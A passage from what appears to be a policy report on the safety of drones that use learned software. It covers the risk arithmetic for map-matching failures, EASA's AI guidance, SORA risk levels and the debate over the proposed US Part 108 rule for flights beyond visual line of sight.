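Here $s$ is the share of flight time without satellites, $r$ is the rate at which runs of false fixes occur during map matching, $m$ is the share of those runs that the drone's other checks miss, and $h$ is the chance that a missed run takes the drone somewhere dangerous. If $s$ is 2%, $r$ is one per 100 hours, and $m$ and $h$ are both 10%, there would be one dangerous event in 500,000 flight hours, a fifth of the claimed rate.

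The maker can estimate $r$ quickly from the background comparisons. To show that the checks miss fewer than 10% of false runs, it needs about 30 separate false runs with none missed. At one false run per 100 hours, that takes 3,000 hours, or about five weeks with 20 drones. The maker would have to estimate $h$ from simulated flights that start from a wrong position.

**Monitoring in service.** The fleet keeps making the comparisons after approval. At 2,400 hours a month, the maker should expect about 24 runs of false fixes, give or take five. If there are 40 in November, something has changed, perhaps the leaves or the map, and the operator should stop relying on map matching until someone finds the cause.

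The argument is weakest when it is extended to places where the drone has not been tested. If a new district contains two estates with the same plan, the odometry check may miss every false run there, which raises $m$ from 10% to 100%. The share of time without satellites can also change. In northern Poland, interference was present for about 12% of July 2026. With both changes, the same drone and software would have a dangerous event about once in 8,300 hours, twelve times the claimed rate.

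Background comparisons also apply better to some kinds of satellite signal loss than to others. Jamming does not change the camera's view of the ground, so tests with good reception are a fair guide to how well matching works under jamming. Between tall buildings, the signal and the camera view both get worse, so comparisons are missing where the drone would need the match.

The safety case should not rely on the operator to notice a false position. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" When a drone is out of sight and its position estimate is wrong, the answer is no, because the operator's map shows the same wrong position.

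### Europe's rules for learned software

EASA has been writing guidance on machine-learning software for several years but has no binding rules in force for it yet. The guidance sorts systems by how much a person is involved. At Level 1, the software assists a person. At Level 2, it acts by itself under human oversight, which fits a police drone with an operator watching. At Level 3, it acts with little or no human intervention during operation, which fits a delivery drone that flies its whole route alone.

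The main guidance is EASA's concept paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, which covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA presents it as a first set of usable objectives that will later feed into formal rules. Until then, makers can use it to prepare for approval. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which extends aviation's checks on ordinary software to the data and training behind a model. One of its worked examples is a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway.

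In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3, including flights with the human at a distance or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The agency took comments until 12 August.

The binding rules are to come through two formal proposals. The first, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it sets detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems include data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The proposal is general and does not yet change the rules for any particular kind of aircraft.

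The second proposal is meant to do that, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that it would follow in 2026. EASA's account of its work for a September 2026 conference lists the first proposal and the concept papers but no second proposal. EASA's rulemaking plan is also based on Issue 02, so the drones with the least human involvement may wait longest for rules written for them.

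### SORA

Under European rules, whether a drone may fly a risky mission depends on the whole flight. Patrol and delivery flights beyond visual line of sight normally fall into the "specific" category, for which the operator needs an authorisation. The standard way to apply is with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Version 2.5 of SORA is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

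SORA aims for less than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and less than one mid-air collision per ten million hours in airspace where pilots mainly keep clear of one another by eye. Where air traffic controllers separate the aircraft, the limit for collisions is one per billion hours. Its ten steps amount to the following:

1. The operator describes the flight and works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower the class.
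2. The operator works out an air risk class from how often the drone is likely to meet other aircraft.
3. The two classes together give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level).
4. The operator shows that the drone will stay within its area and that the operation meets 17 safety objectives, with stronger evidence at higher levels.

Each level up allows a tenth as many losses of control, from one in ten hours at SAIL I to one in a million at SAIL VI. A rough calculation shows why the limit depends so much on the ground below. If $D$ is the number of people per square metre and a falling drone kills anyone within an area $A$, the allowed crash rate is

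$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{10^{-6}}{D\,A}$$

The table uses an area of 10 square metres and ignores the shelter that roofs provide.

| Ground below | People per km² | Allowed crash rate | Clean hours to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 10 | One in 100 hours | 300 |
| Suburb | 1,000 | One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| Dense city | 5,000 | One in 50,000 hours | 150,000 |

A small company can fly 300 hours in a few weeks but will never fly 150,000 before it has permission, so the 17 objectives substitute for the missing hours. They cover the competence of the designer and operator, maintenance, training, the radio link, human error and bad weather.

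How closely the design is checked depends on the SAIL. At SAIL III the designer declares that the drone meets the design objectives, according to EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS*. At SAIL IV the designer needs a design verification report, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* (2025). Urban deliveries can fall below SAIL IV. In July 2026 sUAS News carried the announcement of Spain's first SAIL III authorisation for urban delivery flights beyond visual line of sight.

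SORA has two gaps that matter for the functions in this report. None of its 17 objectives is specific to learned software, so an image detector trained on data falls under the same general design and reliability objectives as a conventional altitude controller. Its measure of risk also covers only deaths among people on the ground and in other aircraft, so a patrol drone that repeatedly sent officers after the wrong person could still meet every objective. National authorities may add other kinds of harm, such as loss of privacy, but SORA does not require them to.

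### Part 108

In the United States, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flight beyond visual line of sight, on 7 August 2025. The final version has been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July 2026. The law required the FAA to publish it by 7 December, but the agency missed that deadline, as Ryan (2026) reported the next day in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The details below come from the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

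Part 108 would replace case-by-case waivers with permits for lower-risk operations and certificates for the rest. The drone could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with its load and would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Instead, the maker would test it against industry standards that the FAA accepts, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. The maker would then formally declare that the design complies. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* warns that this declaration would make the maker fully liable.

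According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), the proposal requires a drone's software to be reliable, along with its structure and hardware. How strictly this would apply to a learned detector depends on the industry standards. A standard could require held-out tests and a measured miss rate, or only a documented development process.

People would also have less direct control, because a "flight coordinator" would give high-level commands through an automated system. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that operators objected because this effectively rules out flying the drone by hand. Losing manual control would remove one of the fallbacks described in the previous chapter, so the automatic ones would have to be better.

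Drones would have to give way everywhere to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that drones would have to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C) and over the most densely populated of five categories of ground. Ryan reports that elsewhere a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to give way to the drone, with exceptions near airports and heliports.

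A crop duster pilot would find it very difficult to spot and avoid a drone. From 500 metres, a drone one metre across looks as big as a 1.4-millimetre speck held at arm's length. At a closing speed of 80 m/s, the pilot has about six seconds to see it and turn, usually while flying low over a field.

### The case that the rules are too slow

Drone companies object most strongly to the slow pace of US rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA set up a committee on these flights in June 2021, whose members included Amazon and the delivery company Wing. It published a proposed rule four years later, nearly 11 months after its legal deadline, and has now missed the deadline for the final rule. Scott Shtofman of AUVSI, the drone industry's main trade association, said operators had built their plans around the timeline Congress set.

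Delay also carries safety risks. CSIS, the Washington research institute, points to Hurricane Helene in 2024, when drones searched for survivors and passable roads in North Carolina. The rule that operators must keep their drones in sight limited the flights that could have helped most, such as long runs along flooded highways.

Operators who already fly under waivers have a more specific complaint. DLA Piper reports that the proposal would end new waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight under the old rule and give current waiver holders no clear route to the new one. Operators' associations want the FAA to recognise safety records, which is reasonable if the records include hours flown as well as accidents. An operator with 2,000 hours without a crash has shown a crash rate below one in about 670 hours, which is good enough over farmland but far too high over a city.

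Drones are flying despite the delay, and more than 1,000 public safety agencies already had waivers by February 2026. The number of drones is growing under individual permissions, without a common standard for what they must detect. So people who favour slow rules because they want fewer risky flights are not getting what they want either.

EASA's rules also lag behind research. Its main guidance excludes language models for now, but researchers already fly drones with models that follow spoken or written instructions.

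### The case that they ask too little

Pilots' groups hold this view of Part 108. Ryan reports that AOPA wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position, and that it asked the FAA for a revised proposal before any final rule. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warns that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Both groups are worried about collisions, whatever technology fails to prevent them. But using a camera to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position takes a learned model, so a requirement to do it would force makers to measure how often that model fails, which nobody has to do without the requirement.

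CSIS objects to the proposal's use of population density to decide where drones need independent detection. Density is a good measure of how many people a falling drone might hit, but crop dusters and rescue helicopters fly low over empty country, so it is a poor measure of how many aircraft a drone might meet. CSIS would require independent detection wherever a drone has a meaningful chance of meeting an aircraft that does not broadcast. It also thinks the proposal says too little about maintenance standards and doubts that the FAA has enough inspectors. GAO found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

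Some manufacturers reply that even the limited requirement is technically unrealistic and that more crewed aircraft should carry a transmitter. Many operators agree, and Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch* reports their argument that giving drones priority over aircraft without transmitters would reduce the need for expensive sensors on the drone. They are right that transmitters make aircraft easier to detect. A receiver can detect a transmitter 10 kilometres away in fog, whereas the camera system described in the chapter on obstacles reached about 700 metres in its flight tests. But private pilots say that many older aircraft cannot reasonably carry the equipment. Changing the right of way before those aircraft have transmitters would shift the risk to their pilots, who are least able to see the drone coming.

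Self-declaration is the weaker part of the proposal when the software is learned. Liability gives a maker a strong reason to be careful, but it works mainly after an accident. A maker can also sincerely declare a detector reliable based on a test set that resembles its training data. The FAA could ask for the miss rate at places outside the training data, the number of independent cases behind that rate, and the software version it applies to, all of which a maker with a good safety case would already have.
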